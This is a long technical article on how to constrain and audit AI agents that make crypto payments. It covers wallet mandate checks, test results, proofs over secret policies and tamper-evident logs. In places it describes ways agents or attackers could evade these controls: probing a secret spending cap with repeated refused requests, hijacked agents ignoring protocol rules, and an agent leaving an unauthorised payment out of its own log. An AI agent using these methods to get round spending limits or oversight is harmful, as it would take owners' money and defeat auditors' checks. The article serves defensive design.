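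Simulation runs the payment on a copy of the blockchain and reports which balances change. For the permit, no balance changes. For the weekly delegation, the first 25 USDC reaches the seller as intended, but the simulation stops there, so it doesn't show the other 75 USDC. A simulator can also check for leftover allowances, which would detect the permit but not the delegation, because a delegation isn't an allowance. x402's specification for exact-price payments nevertheless has facilitators verify delegations "entirely through simulation".

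### Results on 2,130 objects

To measure these failures, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects of 13 types, each with its own mandate. Some were correct, and others had planted faults, such as a payee address sharing its first and last four digits with the real one, cents read as dollars, or an authorisation that lasted one second too long. The researchers then ran 62,979 short attack programs against the objects on a local blockchain, using the published code of Permit2, x402's settlement contracts and MetaMask's delegation system. A program might submit a permit at once and spend the allowance a month later, or use a delegation in every period it overlapped. An object counted as unauthorised if any program moved money outside its mandate. By this test, 1,680 objects were unauthorised and the other 450 were sound.

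| Check | Unauthorised objects accepted |
|---|---|
| Payee, amount, token and chain match | 570 of 1,680 |
| The same, with an expiry check | 295 of 1,680 |
| The same again, for approved types of object only | 175 of 1,680 |
| Allow-list of addresses, with amount, token and chain | 646 of 1,680 |
| Simulation of the intended payment | 840 of 1,680 |
| Simulation and a search for leftover allowances | 630 of 1,680 |
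| x402 verification against a bill that follows the mandate | 120 of 780 |
| x402 verification against the merchant's own bill | 690 of 780 |
| Closure | 0 of 1,680 |

Closure also accepted all 450 sound objects. The x402 rows have a smaller denominator because x402's checks apply to only some of the 13 types. Even with an honest bill, x402 verification let through 120 objects, because it compares the payment's deadline with the current time rather than with the date the buyer set.

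The field and expiry checks combined with the allow-list still passed 265 unauthorised objects. Ninety of these were permits and Permit2 messages like the coffee example. In one case, the permit was for 285.09 USDC with a deadline about 31 hours after signing, but an attack program sent the full amount to the attacker's address almost 32 days after signing.

The remaining 175 vary in seriousness. Thirty were pairs of authorisations for a single purchase, which an agent might produce by retrying after a slow reply. Each pair let the merchant collect twice. Ninety became valid before the mandate began. The other 55 exceeded the cap by a few of the token's smallest units, which for USDC are millionths of a dollar. A strict test has to catch these, although the amounts are trivial.

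The proportions in the table don't estimate how often a check would fail in real use, because the researchers made 30 objects for each fault and type, which gives a rare mistake as much weight as a common one. Nobody has yet measured how often agents ask for each kind of signature.

The tests also show how much the type of object affects the damage from a mistake. If software gets the decimals wrong and asks to transfer a trillion times too much, the transfer fails for lack of funds. An allowance with the same mistake succeeds, and the spender can take the whole balance.

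### Testing by the checker's own authors

A score of zero errors in both directions would normally be suspicious, and here the same people wrote the checker, the planted faults and the attacks. If they had misunderstood how a contract works, the checker and the attacks could have contained the same mistake, and the score would not have revealed it.

They added two tests to guard against this. The first used a fuzzer, a tool that generates its own sequences of actions. They ran it on 71 of the objects, and it broke 49 of the 56 unauthorised ones and none of the sound ones. Of the seven it missed, five required hitting a precise second or amount, and two required a particular sequence of steps. The fuzzer used the researchers' code for submitting and spending, so it was only partly independent.

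For the second test, they made 22 altered copies of the checker, each with one rule weakened, to see whether the 2,130 objects would expose the change. Fifteen copies wrongly accepted or refused at least one object. Another six reported the wrong reason or failed under a looser definition of authorisation, which also exposed the change. Weakening the remaining rule made no practical difference. One of the six copies treated a permit's deadline as the end of spending, the same mistake as in the coffee example. It still refused every permit, because permits also fail on recipients.

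During development, the checker and the attack software disagreed several times. Each time, the researchers traced the fault to the attack software and fixed it, and they report that they never changed the checker to fit. Their list of repairs is candid and believable. In one case, for example, the attack software had signed a new permit on the victim's behalf. But because the final zero came after these repairs, it is weaker evidence than a first run against someone else's attacks would be.

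The stronger evidence is the researchers' proof that the computed limits cover every possible transfer, as long as the contracts behave as their source code says. The checker is about 230 lines of Python, short enough for an outsider to read in full, as Anderson's test for a reference monitor requires. A typical decision takes at most 12 microseconds. The researchers have restricted access to the attack sequences and raw signing data, which makes the whole experiment harder to repeat.

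The proof also assumes that a wallet's own transfers reach the blockchain at the moment of signing, but in practice they can reach it later. Thirty of the 450 sound objects were ordinary transfers that passed only because of this assumption. You and colleagues recommend that a real wallet refuse such transfers whenever the mandate has a deadline.

They also connected the checker to x402's standard client software for two trial purchases on a local blockchain. Payments of 25 USDC to the approved shop went through both by direct transfer authorisation and by a Permit2 message with a witness. The shop then quoted 26 USDC on the Permit2 route. The client's own limit was 40 USDC and the buyer had 75 USDC left, but the checker refused before anything was signed because the mandate allowed at most 25 USDC.

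### What a sound authorisation leaves open

An object can pass all five tests and still cause problems, because the mandate in those tests doesn't specify who submits the payment or which order it pays for. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same group, examines both questions.

Anyone who holds an ordinary ERC-3009 transfer authorisation can submit it. In a sample of 26,653 authorisations used to move USDC on Base between May and November 2026, 98.7% went through a route open to any holder. A stranger who intercepts one can't redirect the money or change the amount, but can hold it until shortly before it expires, or submit it before the facilitator does, so that the merchant sees a failed payment for an order the buyer has paid for. Half of the authorisations that the researchers could decode had less than about five minutes left when used,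 which limits the delay, but 0.6% had more than 30 days.

The ERC-3009 signature also doesn't cover the web address or the other details of the bill, according to the documentation for MPP, another payment protocol for agents. A merchant that checks only the payee and the amount could therefore accept one payment as proof for two orders at the same price. For 40.1% of the authorisations in a comparable subset of the sample, another authorisation with the same payer, payee and amount was valid at the same time. Merchants that record which authorisation came with which order don't have this problem, but the sample can't show how many merchants do this.

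The problem with the order can be fixed by filling the authorisation's single-use number with a hash of the mandate's terms instead of a random value. Anyone who has the terms can then recompute the number, much as a contract recomputes an action commitment. Controlling who submits the payment is harder. If a separate facilitator is to submit it and the merchant has only an ordinary account, the money must pass through a contract that checks the facilitator and forwards the payment. The paper's version of this contract raised the cost of a payment from $0.00072 to $0.00090, an increase equal to about 3% of the sample's median payment of $0.0055.

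It also makes the wallet's screen less useful. When the group tried it in MetaMask, the recipient field showed the forwarding contract's address, and neither the merchant nor the order appeared in readable form. A person approving that payment has to trust that software has checked the terms.

### What a wallet should refuse

For an agent working under a mandate with named payees, a cap and an end date, a wallet should refuse to sign:

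- approvals, permits and Permit2 messages that leave the recipient to the spender
- delegations without a total limit, a fixed payee, a restriction to `transfer` and an end date
- ordinary transfers with no expiry
- authorisations that start before the mandate or outlast it
- anything addressed to a contract whose behaviour the wallet has no rule for, or that installs unknown code on the owner's account

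The wallet should also add up the authorisations that are still usable. Two authorisations for 25 USDC each would pass separately under a 25 USDC mandate, but their total exceeds it. AP2 tries to prevent this by forbidding an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, but a hijacked agent can ignore that rule, and a token contract doesn't enforce it. The wallet can reserve the money when it signs the first authorisation, as a budget counter would. Before signing a replacement, it can wait for the first authorisation to expire, or cancel that authorisation and wait for the cancellation to reach the chain.

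A refusal should name the tests that failed. If an honest agent learns that a permit failed the "recipients" and "time" tests, it can ask for a transfer authorisation instead, if the shop accepts one.

Refusing every approval would break legitimate payments, since a buyer who wants to pay through Permit2 has to approve it first. x402 has an option in which the facilitator pays the network fee for that step, and one version asks the wallet to sign an approval for an unlimited amount. In the test, the field check, the stricter simulation and the list of approved types refused every such request. Closure allowed them, on the grounds that Permit2 can't move anything without a further signature, which the wallet will also check. This is reasonable only if the wallet checks every later signature, including those the owner makes by hand on another website.

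Other payments fail because the checker has no rule for them. Circle offers a batching service whose messages use the ERC-3009 format but are addressed to Circle's own contract instead of the USDC contract. A checker can't assume that these messages have the format's usual effect, so it must refuse them until somebody reads the contract and writes a rule. When You and colleagues removed the list of trusted settlement contracts from their checker, it refused 150 of the 450 sound objects.

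An owner who finds this too strict could decide to trust the payee. Then a Permit2 allowance for the seller can pass if it ends in time, because money the seller sends elsewhere counts as paid to the seller. The coffee permit still fails because its allowance never ends. Under this looser rule, however, money that a thief sends elsewhere using the seller's key also counts as paid to the seller.

An out-of-date list of contracts can make the wallet unsafe if the operator of a listed contract can replace its code, as the operator of USDC can. The wallet would go on applying the old rule to new behaviour, so whoever maintains the list has to watch for upgrades and suspend an entry when its code changes. You et al. say that an out-of-date list harms usability but never safety. They are right about contracts missing from the list, which the wallet refuses, but not about listed contracts whose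 code can be replaced.

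## What a verdict proves

The signing service has to rely on the result of these checks a moment later, and an auditor or an unpaid supplier may need it a year later. An "allowed" for the same 0.05 ETH withdrawal can come on its own, with a signature or with a mathematical proof, and each form justifies a different conclusion.

### Evidence that can come with an answer

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the reader must still trust |
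|---|---|---|
| Unsigned answer | Some software returned "allowed" over this connection | The connection, the decision point and everyone who can edit the log |
| Signed verdict | The holder of a particular key signed these exact words | That the signer applied the policy, applied it correctly and kept the key safe |
| Verdict that anyone can recompute | These rules and these inputs give this answer | That the inputs were true and the rules were the right ones |
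| Attestation from secure hardware | A particular program, running in isolation, signed the record | The hardware's maker, the program and the data it received |
| Zero-knowledge proof against secret rules | Rules on record, run through a known program, gave this answer for this action | The rules, the program and the proof system |

An unsigned verdict is enough inside a single program, where nothing can come between the decision point and the signing step. It is poor evidence after the money has moved, because anyone who can edit the log can write "allowed" into it.

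A signed verdict remains useful after people copy and store it, and the signer cannot easily disown it. But a service could sign the same verdict without reading the policy, so the signature is no evidence that anyone applied a policy. Fatonie and colleagues raise this objection to relying on an outside service's signature.

To recompute a verdict, an outsider needs the rules, the transaction and every other input the decision point used. For a daily cap, that includes how much the agent had already spent, and for a cap in dollars, it includes the asset's price. Those inputs are usually in the operator's own records, so they are often harder to disclose than the rules.

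The method also requires the same inputs to give the same answer every time. A contributor to the discussion of the secret-policy draft, babyblueviper1, runs a service in which a language model reviews proposed actions. The service publishes its rubric, and each signed verdict includes a hash that covers the rubric and a set of tests. The contributor downloaded the public rubric, recomputed the hash and matched it to a live verdict, according to the thread that Fatonie and colleagues opened. The match shows which rubric the service committed to, but it doesn't let anyone recompute the approval because, as babyblueviper1 acknowledges, the model may answer differently on a second run.

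When outsiders can't rerun the program, secure hardware offers evidence about it. The program runs in an enclave, a part of the computer that even the machine's administrators can't inspect or alter while it runs. The hardware hashes the software inside the enclave and signs a statement linking this hash, called a measurement, to the enclave's signing key. A reader can then compare the measurement with that of the operator's published software.

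In *Pay with confidence*, Duffy and Shadab describe a payment system of this kind. Duffy's company, Solv Labs, runs the policy engine, and Shadab's, ICME Labs, supplies a zero-knowledge proof of the policy check. A service in an Amazon enclave signs the record before the payment goes out. As they describe it, the policy engine is separate from this signing service. An enclave that only signs records would also sign a false one, so the evidence that the policy was applied has to come from ICME's proof.

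Duffy and Shadab report that each payment took less than four seconds, including less than one second for the checks. They don't give the number of payments, and their system had refused payments only in unit tests. Third parties can verify the records, though with tools from the two companies that built the system. Duffy and Shadab acknowledge that a record doesn't show that the agent chose wisely or that the policy was correct.

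A website hides these differences when it marks all such records "verified". A contributor to the discussion of *ERC-8004*, a draft standard for public registries of agents, warns that several valid claims can look alike in these registries. One entry might mean that somebody identified the agent, another that a proof passed, and another that measured software carried out the action. The secret-policy code on Ethereum's standards site therefore labels each published verdict with the method used to reach it.

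### How a proof works when the rules are secret

The draft by Fatonie and colleagues is for an operator that screens payments under rules it won't publish. For the 0.05 ETH withdrawal, the process runs as follows:

1. The operator hashes its rules and enters the hash in a public registry, under its own ID and a version number. The registry combines all its entries into a single hash, the policy root.
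2. The agent proposes the withdrawal to the operator's engine. The engine holds the rules, and the agent never sees them.
3. The engine runs a policy program. The rules and the details of the action are private inputs, while the fields of the verdict are public.
4. If the program allows the withdrawal, the engine produces a proof that it ran correctly on those inputs.
5. The guard contract checks the proof with a verification key, a short piece of data that belongs to one particular program.

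The registry arranges its hashes in a tree where each hash combines the two below it. Anyone who knows one entry can show that it is in the tree by supplying the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, without revealing the other entries.

In step 3, the program must enforce four conditions:

```
hash(rules)                                   is in the registry under the policy root
keccak256(action details)                     =  action commitment
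evaluate(rules, action)                       =  decision
hash(domain, agent, commitment, action number) =  nullifier
```

The program has to compute the decision itself. If it accepted the decision as an input, the operator could enter "allow" and get a valid proof for any payment.

When the proof passes, the guard has verified that the engine had rules matching a hash in the registry, and that this program returned "allow" for those rules and this withdrawal. The proof doesn't reveal whether the cap was 0.1 ETH or 50 ETH.

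Hashing rules hides them only if nobody can guess them. If a policy were a single cap, set in steps of 0.01 ETH up to 10 ETH, an outsider could hash all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matched. The draft therefore requires operators with guessable rules to add a long random value, a salt, before hashing. It rejects the registry standard's usual method, which mixes a secret key into each entry, on the grounds that an auditor who had the rules couldn't check them without the key. But an auditor would also need the salt, so the two methods differ less than the draft suggests.

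The first condition appears to leave a gap. Operators must keep every old version of their rules in the registry, so today's policy root also covers last year's rules. Because the verdict has no field for the version number, as the draft stands, an operator could apply last year's rules, show that their hash lies under today's root, and pass the guard's check that the root is current. The grace period for replaced rules would not prevent this. A builder can close the gap by making the version number public and having the guard compare it with the current one.

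### One program for every policy

Proof systems work on circuits. A circuit is a computation written as a fixed set of equations that hold only if every step is right. Each circuit has its own verification key.

Fatonie and colleagues rule out the obvious approach of turning the policy itself into a circuit, because every rule change would then produce a new key and require the operator to deploy a new checking contract on every chain. An operator that changed its rules weekly and worked on five chains would need 260 deployments a year.

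They require an interpreter instead, a single program that reads any policy written in its language. The rules go in as private data. Raising the cap changes the hash in the registry but not the program, so the verification key stays the same. The proofs take more computation to produce, because the circuit has to handle every kind of rule in the language even when a policy uses only one. The operator does this extra computation on its own machines, whereas new keys would create work for everyone who checks its verdicts.

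A fixed interpreter also makes it possible to detect tampering with the interpreter itself. A rule change must not alter the key, so a new key means a new interpreter, and the registry announces each new interpreter. The draft advises treating an unannounced key change like a revocation, because a new interpreter can change what every rule means without changing the rules.

Another proposal on Ethereum's standards site, for compliance proofs, uses a separate circuit and key for each type of proof. Its administrator publishes the weights that the proofs depend on and records every change to them. That may be enough when there are few types of check, they rarely change, and the settings don't have to be secret.

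### What the published code can prove

The accompanying code has lagged behind the design. It used its stand-in proof checker until 30 July 2026, when a real proof passed the guard and the authors announced a working circuit.

Each item on that circuit's allowlist was an action commitment, so the operator had to list the withdrawal, including its amount and action number, before the engine could prove that the policy permitted it. The proof was valid, but the decision that the payment was acceptable had already been made outside the engine. On 5 August, Fatonie and colleagues noted that they had built a compiled policy, the approach their draft rejects, and that the interpreter existed only as a sketch.

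By the end of August, the draft described an "interpreter circuit" that takes the rules as private input. Fatonie and colleagues write that the circuit enforces the action commitment, the nullifier and the executor. They don't mention that it checks whether the rules are the registered ones or whether applying them gives the decision, the two conditions that make the proof evidence about a policy. Comments in the code on Ethereum's site tie refusals to lists, which suggests that the rules still don't go beyond lists.

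The circuit may well enforce more than its description covers. Until someone independent confirms that it does, an owner shouldn't rely on this code to prove that a payment was under a cap. A builder can check by looking for the two conditions in the circuit and then trying to prove "allow" for a payment that the rules forbid.

### Whether a signature would do

During the review of the draft, SamWilsn asked why the operator can't run the check and sign the answer itself if nobody else knows the rules.

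One author replied that the proof is for a third party, whose contract needs to verify that an agent stayed within a private mandate. The agent can prove this without revealing the mandate. That is a good use of a zero-knowledge proof, but in the draft the operator's engine makes the proof and the agent never has the rules. The reply is closer to *ERC-8366*, a separate proposal for private spending policies in which the agent makes the proof. The proof has an obvious purpose there, because nobody would accept an agent's signature alone as evidence that it had behaved. *ERC-8366* describes the draft's engine as trusted, which lends some support to SamWilsn's question.

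Fatonie and colleagues also record the reply that a signature requires blind trust in the operator's honesty. This is closer to the truth, but the operator also writes the rules and could permit anything by changing them.

What the proof adds is a trace of the change. Suppose one of the operator's employees takes a bribe to let a 5 ETH payment past a 0.1 ETH cap. With signed verdicts, the employee signs "allowed", and the result looks like any honest verdict. With proofs, the employee first has to register rules that permit the payment. The hash of those rules stays in the registry, and an auditor can later demand to see the rules behind it. (If the version gap is open, the employee could also reuse an old and laxer set, which would be harder to notice.)

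An owner whose rules are just a spending cap and a list of suppliers normally needs only a signed verdict from a decision point the owner runs. If outsiders need to check the verdict and the rules aren't sensitive, publishing the rules is more useful than a zero-knowledge proof because outsiders can also see whether the rules make sense. A proof is worth using when the rules must stay secret and the people relying on the verdict don't trust the operator to apply them. Secure hardware can also work for these people if they trust its maker and the policy check itself runs inside it.

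### Secret rules and the refused agent

The case for secrecy is strongest in fraud screening. If an operator published that it reviews payments above $900 to accounts less than a week old, thieves would send $890 or wait eight days.

Keeping the rules secret protects them less than it may seem to. The draft hides the rules but not the payments, and every allowed payment on a public chain reveals something about what the rules permit. An agent can learn more by requesting payments and seeing which are refused. If the cap is between 0 and 1 ETH and refusals carry no penalty, ten well-chosen requests can locate it to within 0.001 ETH, since each answer halves the range. A contributor to the thread warned Fatonie and colleagues that an agent could keep altering a transaction until it passed if refused attempts left no record. The type of refusal also reveals whether a recipient is on a forbidden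 list or on no list at all.

The paper lists another leak among its unsolved problems. An interpreter might take longer to produce a proof when one rule applies than when another does, so the time taken could reveal which rule applied. The proof doesn't hide this difference. An operator could make every answer take equally long, but then every answer would be as slow as the slowest.

The refused agent has the opposite complaint, because it cannot tell a harsh rule from an error.

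The draft's reply is to disclose the rules privately to an auditor, which depends on the registry. The auditor hashes the rules and any salt, and compares the result with the registry entry for the version in force at the time. A match shows that the operator has not substituted more lenient rules for the inspection. The auditor can then work out what result the rules should have given for the disputed payment, preferably without using the operator's interpreter.

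This answer works well for a regulator but only partly for the agent. The draft encourages operators to publish who can demand the rules, on what grounds and how quickly, but it doesn't oblige them to disclose anything. A dispute also needs evidence of the refusal. Fatonie and colleagues say that a "deny" verdict could serve as that evidence, since it shows that the operator refused a specific action under a specific root. But in the process they describe, the engine produces a proof only when it allows a payment. If the operator doesn't answer, the agent has nothing to show an auditor.

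Owners who depend on such an operator should get the missing terms into a contract: a signed answer to every request, a named auditor and a deadline. The operator could also disclose old rules once they no longer help thieves, and it should keep secret only the rules that need secrecy. Disclosing an ordinary spending cap, for example, lets an honest agent plan for it and still limits what a thief can take.

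### Valid proofs of wrong answers

An operator can register a policy that permits everything. The resulting proofs will pass every check, because the program did apply the registered policy and the policy permitted the action. Fatonie and colleagues accept this and forbid implementers of the standard from treating a valid verdict as evidence that the policy is safe.

An interpreter that misreads a sensible policy is harder to notice. Suppose the rule is "no more than 0.1 ETH", but the interpreter applies it to the value field, which is zero in a vault withdrawal. It would then allow a withdrawal of 500 ETH. The engine can still correctly prove that the registered program gave that answer for the registered rules, and all nine of the guard's checks pass.

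The misreading interpreter looks the same as a correct one from outside, because both have a key and produce valid proofs. Collecting more proofs doesn't reveal the mistake, since the interpreter makes it every time.

In the discussion of the draft by Fatonie and colleagues, one author therefore separates three questions that people tend to confuse: whether the program applied the registered rules to this payment, whether it gives those rules the meaning the operator intended, and whether the payment was a good idea. The proof settles only the first. babyblueviper1's review service offers an opinion on the third. The second is the easiest to forget, and answering it requires people to examine the program itself.

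The guard's checks can also weaken while the interpreter stays the same. If an operator names a registry of agents and later resets that setting to zero, the guard stops checking that agents exist. The setting is also zero if an operator never named a registry, so a contract reading it cannot distinguish the two cases. Old event logs show the difference, if somebody has kept them. In September, Fatonie and colleagues were discussing a separate flag to show that an operator had once named a registry, but they had already merged the draft without it. For now, anyone who relies on these verdicts should watch for changes to this setting as well as to the key.

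### Who checks the checker

A proof can't establish that the interpreter is right, so a person has to review the interpreter. In the thread that Fatonie and colleagues opened, helmymekaoui-web, who works on containing AI agents, wrote that "a guardrail no one has ever watched fail is indistinguishable from a promise". The contributor asked whether checking must end with a person who reads the specification and judges whether the program matches it.

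babyblueviper1 thought that it must, but that several independent readers could make a mistake much less likely. As an example, the contributor described a recent piece of work on a different problem, a scheme for linking cryptographic keys. Four implementations of one specification had all produced the same numbers.

helmymekaoui-web objected to the word "independent". People can share a blind spot without ever conspiring, for instance if they learned the same meaning for an ambiguous sentence or use the same software tools. Two papers from 1986 support the point.

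*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, reviewed past measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and the charge of the electron. Physicists had repeatedly stated margins of error too small to include what later turned out to be the true value. On helmymekaoui-web's reading, laboratories shared systematic errors and leaned towards the value already in print, so their agreement made a number look more certain than it was.

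John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the same worry on software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safe by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions from one specification, and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. They concluded that the assumption of independent errors "does not hold" for the program they tested. helmymekaoui-web quotes this passage to Fatonie and colleagues.

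Some invented figures show how much a shared blind spot can cost. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a particular error in the interpreter. If they miss it independently, all four do so 0.16% of the time. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's 20% comes from an ambiguous sentence that misleads everybody at once:

```
independent reviewers:   0.2⁴                     =  0.0016
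shared blind spot:       0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1/0.9)⁴   ≈  0.1001
```

Each reviewer is as good as before, but all four now miss the error at once 10% of the time, about sixty times as often as before. Together they do about as well as 1.4 independent reviewers.

babyblueviper1 took the objection seriously and recounted the four implementations. Two were the contributor's own. A third came from a team that had designed the specification with the contributor, in the same conversations during the same week. The fourth author, blockbird, had played no part in the specification, wrote part of the cryptography from published test data instead of using a library, and chose a different library for another part. So there was one group of related checks and one outside check, and only the outside check found a problem, a proof that the public had no way to fetch. This is one anecdote, and an insider might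 have noticed the gap eventually. Still, few people revise their own evidence downwards in public, and the revised count is the more believable one.

Before the review starts, an owner can ask how the reviewers differ, including whether they helped write the specification, saw an earlier implementation, or use the same tools. This is more useful than waiting to see whether they disagree, since good reviewers of a sound program will agree.

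Records can help with this, up to a point. babyblueviper1 suggested identifying each interpreter by a hash of its logic, but different code has different hashes even if the same people wrote it with the same misunderstanding. helmymekaoui-web built a small registry on a test network in which each program's entry also names its "parents", the specification and the method of review. Nobody can overwrite an entry, and a function searches for common ancestors, but it can find only those that people declare. Someone who wants two related reviews to count as independent has a reason to leave the parents out. Fatonie and colleagues reasonably conclude that such an entry should be treated as a signed claim, which others can dispute and which at least shows who made it if it is false.

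The entries also have to be readable. babyblueviper1's service publishes a hash of its language model's name, so that outsiders can tell when the model changes without learning which one it is. One of the draft's authors pointed out that people can compare such a hash but can't dispute it. babyblueviper1 agreed, and promised to state that the hash shows a change of model but not whether the model follows the rubric.

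A computer can do part of the checking for a contract. Anyone can compile the published source code and compare the result, byte by byte, with the program on the blockchain. Several contributors treated this comparison as the point where the chain of checkers stops. If the compiler is sound, a match proves that the deployed program is the published one, but the published code may still contain mistakes. The method also doesn't work for a policy engine on a company's server. According to the thread by Fatonie and colleagues, babyblueviper1 ran into this problem when trying to register the review service, which has no code on a blockchain to hash.

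An owner can learn more by trying to make the interpreter fail. Good test cases include a payment exactly at the cap, a large amount hidden in call data, an empty list of recipients and a token with six decimal places. Someone who did not write the interpreter should work out the expected answers, starting from the owner's intentions.

### Two verdicts on one withdrawal

babyblueviper1 was also the contributor who tested the 0.05 ETH withdrawal on Sepolia. That demonstration put two kinds of evidence side by side, using the draft's published contracts. One verdict came from the secret-policy guard. The other was a signed review from babyblueviper1's own service, which approved the withdrawal "with concerns". Both referred to the same action.

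The guard accepted its verdict and recorded it under the right action commitment, but the proof checker was still the stand-in, so the guard's acceptance was not evidence about any policy. One of the authors had warned babyblueviper1 about this beforehand, and this is stated in the write-up. When the real circuit arrived shortly afterwards, the author explained that the demonstration could use it by replacing the stand-in, once the withdrawal was on the allowlist.

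The review had a different fault. Part of babyblueviper1's service looks for dangerous contract calls and expects raw call data, but the contributor had given it a structured description of the action. The service took the operator's ID from that description and reported it as a call to an unrecognised function. The review's signature was valid and showed that the service had issued this text, including the warning about a function call that didn't exist.

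The same review's signature failed to verify after babyblueviper1 retyped the record and changed the encoding of one character. The check worked correctly, because the bytes had changed, but an auditor who saw only the failure might have suspected forgery.

babyblueviper1 left both mishaps in the published account given to Fatonie and colleagues, which makes the demonstration more useful than a flawless one would have been. On the day, two verdicts approved one withdrawal, yet one rested on a placeholder and the other had partly misread its input. Even with both repaired, they would count as two checks only if each service decoded the transaction for itself. If both worked from the same description supplied by the agent, one false description could fool them together.

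## Keeping a record that can settle a dispute

babyblueviper1 could explain both mishaps on Sepolia because the evidence was still there to examine. A company in a payment dispute may have much less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a bank's payment agent and a customer's treasury agent that settle a payment using only access keys. The limits on each agent's authority are on paper and in separate systems, and neither agent can read them while it runs. If the companies later disagree about the payment, neither has a record connecting it to the agent that made it and the authority behind it.

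To settle such a dispute, the companies would need a log that has a receipt for each policy check and that even a reader who distrusts whoever kept it would believe.

### What one entry contains

Suppose the agent asks to pay a listed supplier 0.05 ETH. Six minutes later a forged invoice leads it to ask for 5 ETH. The signing service could record the two requests like this, with the hashes shortened:

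| Field | Entry 1, allowed | Entry 2, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 12:05:07 UTC | 3 November 2026, 12:11:40 UTC |
| Agent | Number 42, acting for the owner | Number 42, acting for the owner |
| Exact action | Chain 1; to `0x7c…19`; 50,000,000,000,000,000 wei; no call data; counter 31; maximum fee | Chain 1; to `0x7c…19`; 5,000,000,000,000,000,000 wei; no call data; counter 32; maximum fee |
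| Action commitment | `0x8e41…` | `0x27b0…` |
| Inputs | Supplier list 6; hash of invoice 1107 | Supplier list 6; hash of invoice 1108 |
| Policy | Version 6, hash `0x3bd9…` | Version 6, hash `0x3bd9…` |
| Verdict and kind | Allow; allowed | Deny; denied by a rule |
| Result of each rule | Cap: pass. Recipient: pass | Cap: fail. Recipient: pass |
| Method | Fixed rules, engine 2.4, signed verdict | Fixed rules, engine 2.4, signed verdict |
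| Human approver | None needed | None asked |
| Settled transaction | Not known yet | None |
| Link | Start of the log | Hash of entry 1 |
| Signature | Signing service, key 2 | Signing service, key 2 |

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, requires most of these fields, as well as receipts for refused and postponed actions. A refusal is worth recording because it may be the only trace of an attack. Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, proposes signed "denial receipts" with reason codes for this purpose.

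The settled transaction needs its own entry because the outcome is unknown when the service writes entry 1, and editing entry 1 afterwards would break its signature. Entry 3 therefore refers to entry 1 and gives the transaction's hash and block. The payment example in *Provable Authority* (2026) records authorisation, submission, acknowledgement, settlement and reconciliation as separate events.

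The same example shows how to record a human approver. An agent may pay routine invoices by itself, such as one for $3,800, but it has to send a $50,000 proposal for a new vendor to an employee named Jane. Her approval is a one-off exception and doesn't change the agent's own limits. The log should record it as a separate grant from Jane, or a later reader might conclude that the agent could spend $50,000 by itself.

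The policy field must identify the rules that applied at the time of the check. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising agents on the machine where they run, copies the policy and action hashes into each receipt from the record made when the check ran. It never recomputes them from the current policy file. If the owner raises the cap to 10 ETH in December, a receipt rebuilt from the current file would make November's refusal look like a mistake.

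*CATP* also requires the system to save the record before it releases the action. For a wallet, that means saving the entry before signing. If the log's disk is full, the payment has to wait.

### Detecting changes to the log

A signature on each entry shows that nobody without the service's key has altered that entry. To protect the order of the entries and the links between them, the service can join them in a hash chain. With entry 3 as the settlement record, the chain looks like this:

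```
h1 = H(start, entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

H is a hash function, and each result depends on everything before it. If somebody changes 5 ETH to 0.5 ETH in entry 2, h2 and h3 no longer match. Kodathala's gateway recomputes its chain from the beginning and reports whether the first fault is a missing number, a wrong link or altered contents.

A Merkle tree combines the same entries in pairs, as the registry for secret policies does:

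```
a  = H(entry 1)     b = H(entry 2)     c = H(entry 3)
ab = H(a, b)
root = H(ab, c)
```

The tree is useful for showing someone a single entry. If the supplier already has the root, the service can send the supplier entry 1 along with b and c. The supplier hashes entry 1 to get a, combines it with b and then c, and compares the result with the root. The supplier can then confirm that the log contains its payment without reading about the refused 5 ETH. For a log of a million entries, the service would need to send only about 20 hashes like b and c.

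An anchor is a copy of the latest chain hash or root that somebody stores where the log's operator can't change it. This table shows what each method detects:

| Change | Signed entries | Hash chain | Chain or tree with an outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits entry 1 | Yes | Yes, unless they recompute the later hashes | Yes |
| Somebody removes entry 2 | Only as a gap in the numbers | Yes, unless they recompute the later hashes | Yes |
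| Somebody cuts off entry 3 | No | No | Yes, if the anchor covers entry 3 |
| The operator rewrites and re-signs the log | No | No | Yes, for entries the anchor covers |
| The operator shows two readers different logs | No | No | Only if both readers use the same anchor |
| Nobody logged a payment | No | No | No |

Missing entries at the end of a log are easy to overlook because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a design for assistants that watch a shared screen, states that its chain check accepts a log with its last entries missing, and even an empty log.

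An operator who holds the signing key can rebuild the whole chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) therefore argues that readers must trust the operator of an append-only log unless something outside the operator's control protects the log. This outside anchor can be kept on a blockchain, in storage that locks files against changes, or with a timestamping company. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed mandates, proposes timestamps from a provider qualified under the EU's eIDAS regulation, because the law presumes that records with these timestamps are intact.

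Anchoring cost Hua and colleagues only about half a cent per session in fees when they committed hashes to Base every ten records or 30 seconds. But the operator can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor.

It is harder to prevent an operator from showing two readers different logs, since the operator could anchor each version in a different place. The readers have to agree on one place beforehand, such as a contract that accepts only one hash for each hour. They can also compare their latest hashes directly, if they know about each other.

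### Finding payments that nobody logged

Hashing a log cannot reveal a payment that was never entered in it. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two versions of the same month. In one, the agent made two authorised payments and logged both. In the other, it also made a third, unauthorised payment and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who has only the log cannot determine which version occurred, whatever rule they apply.

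*Mandato* claims that an auditor with its log and checkpoints can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. If Zhao is right, this can be true only of entries that somebody submitted to the log. Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

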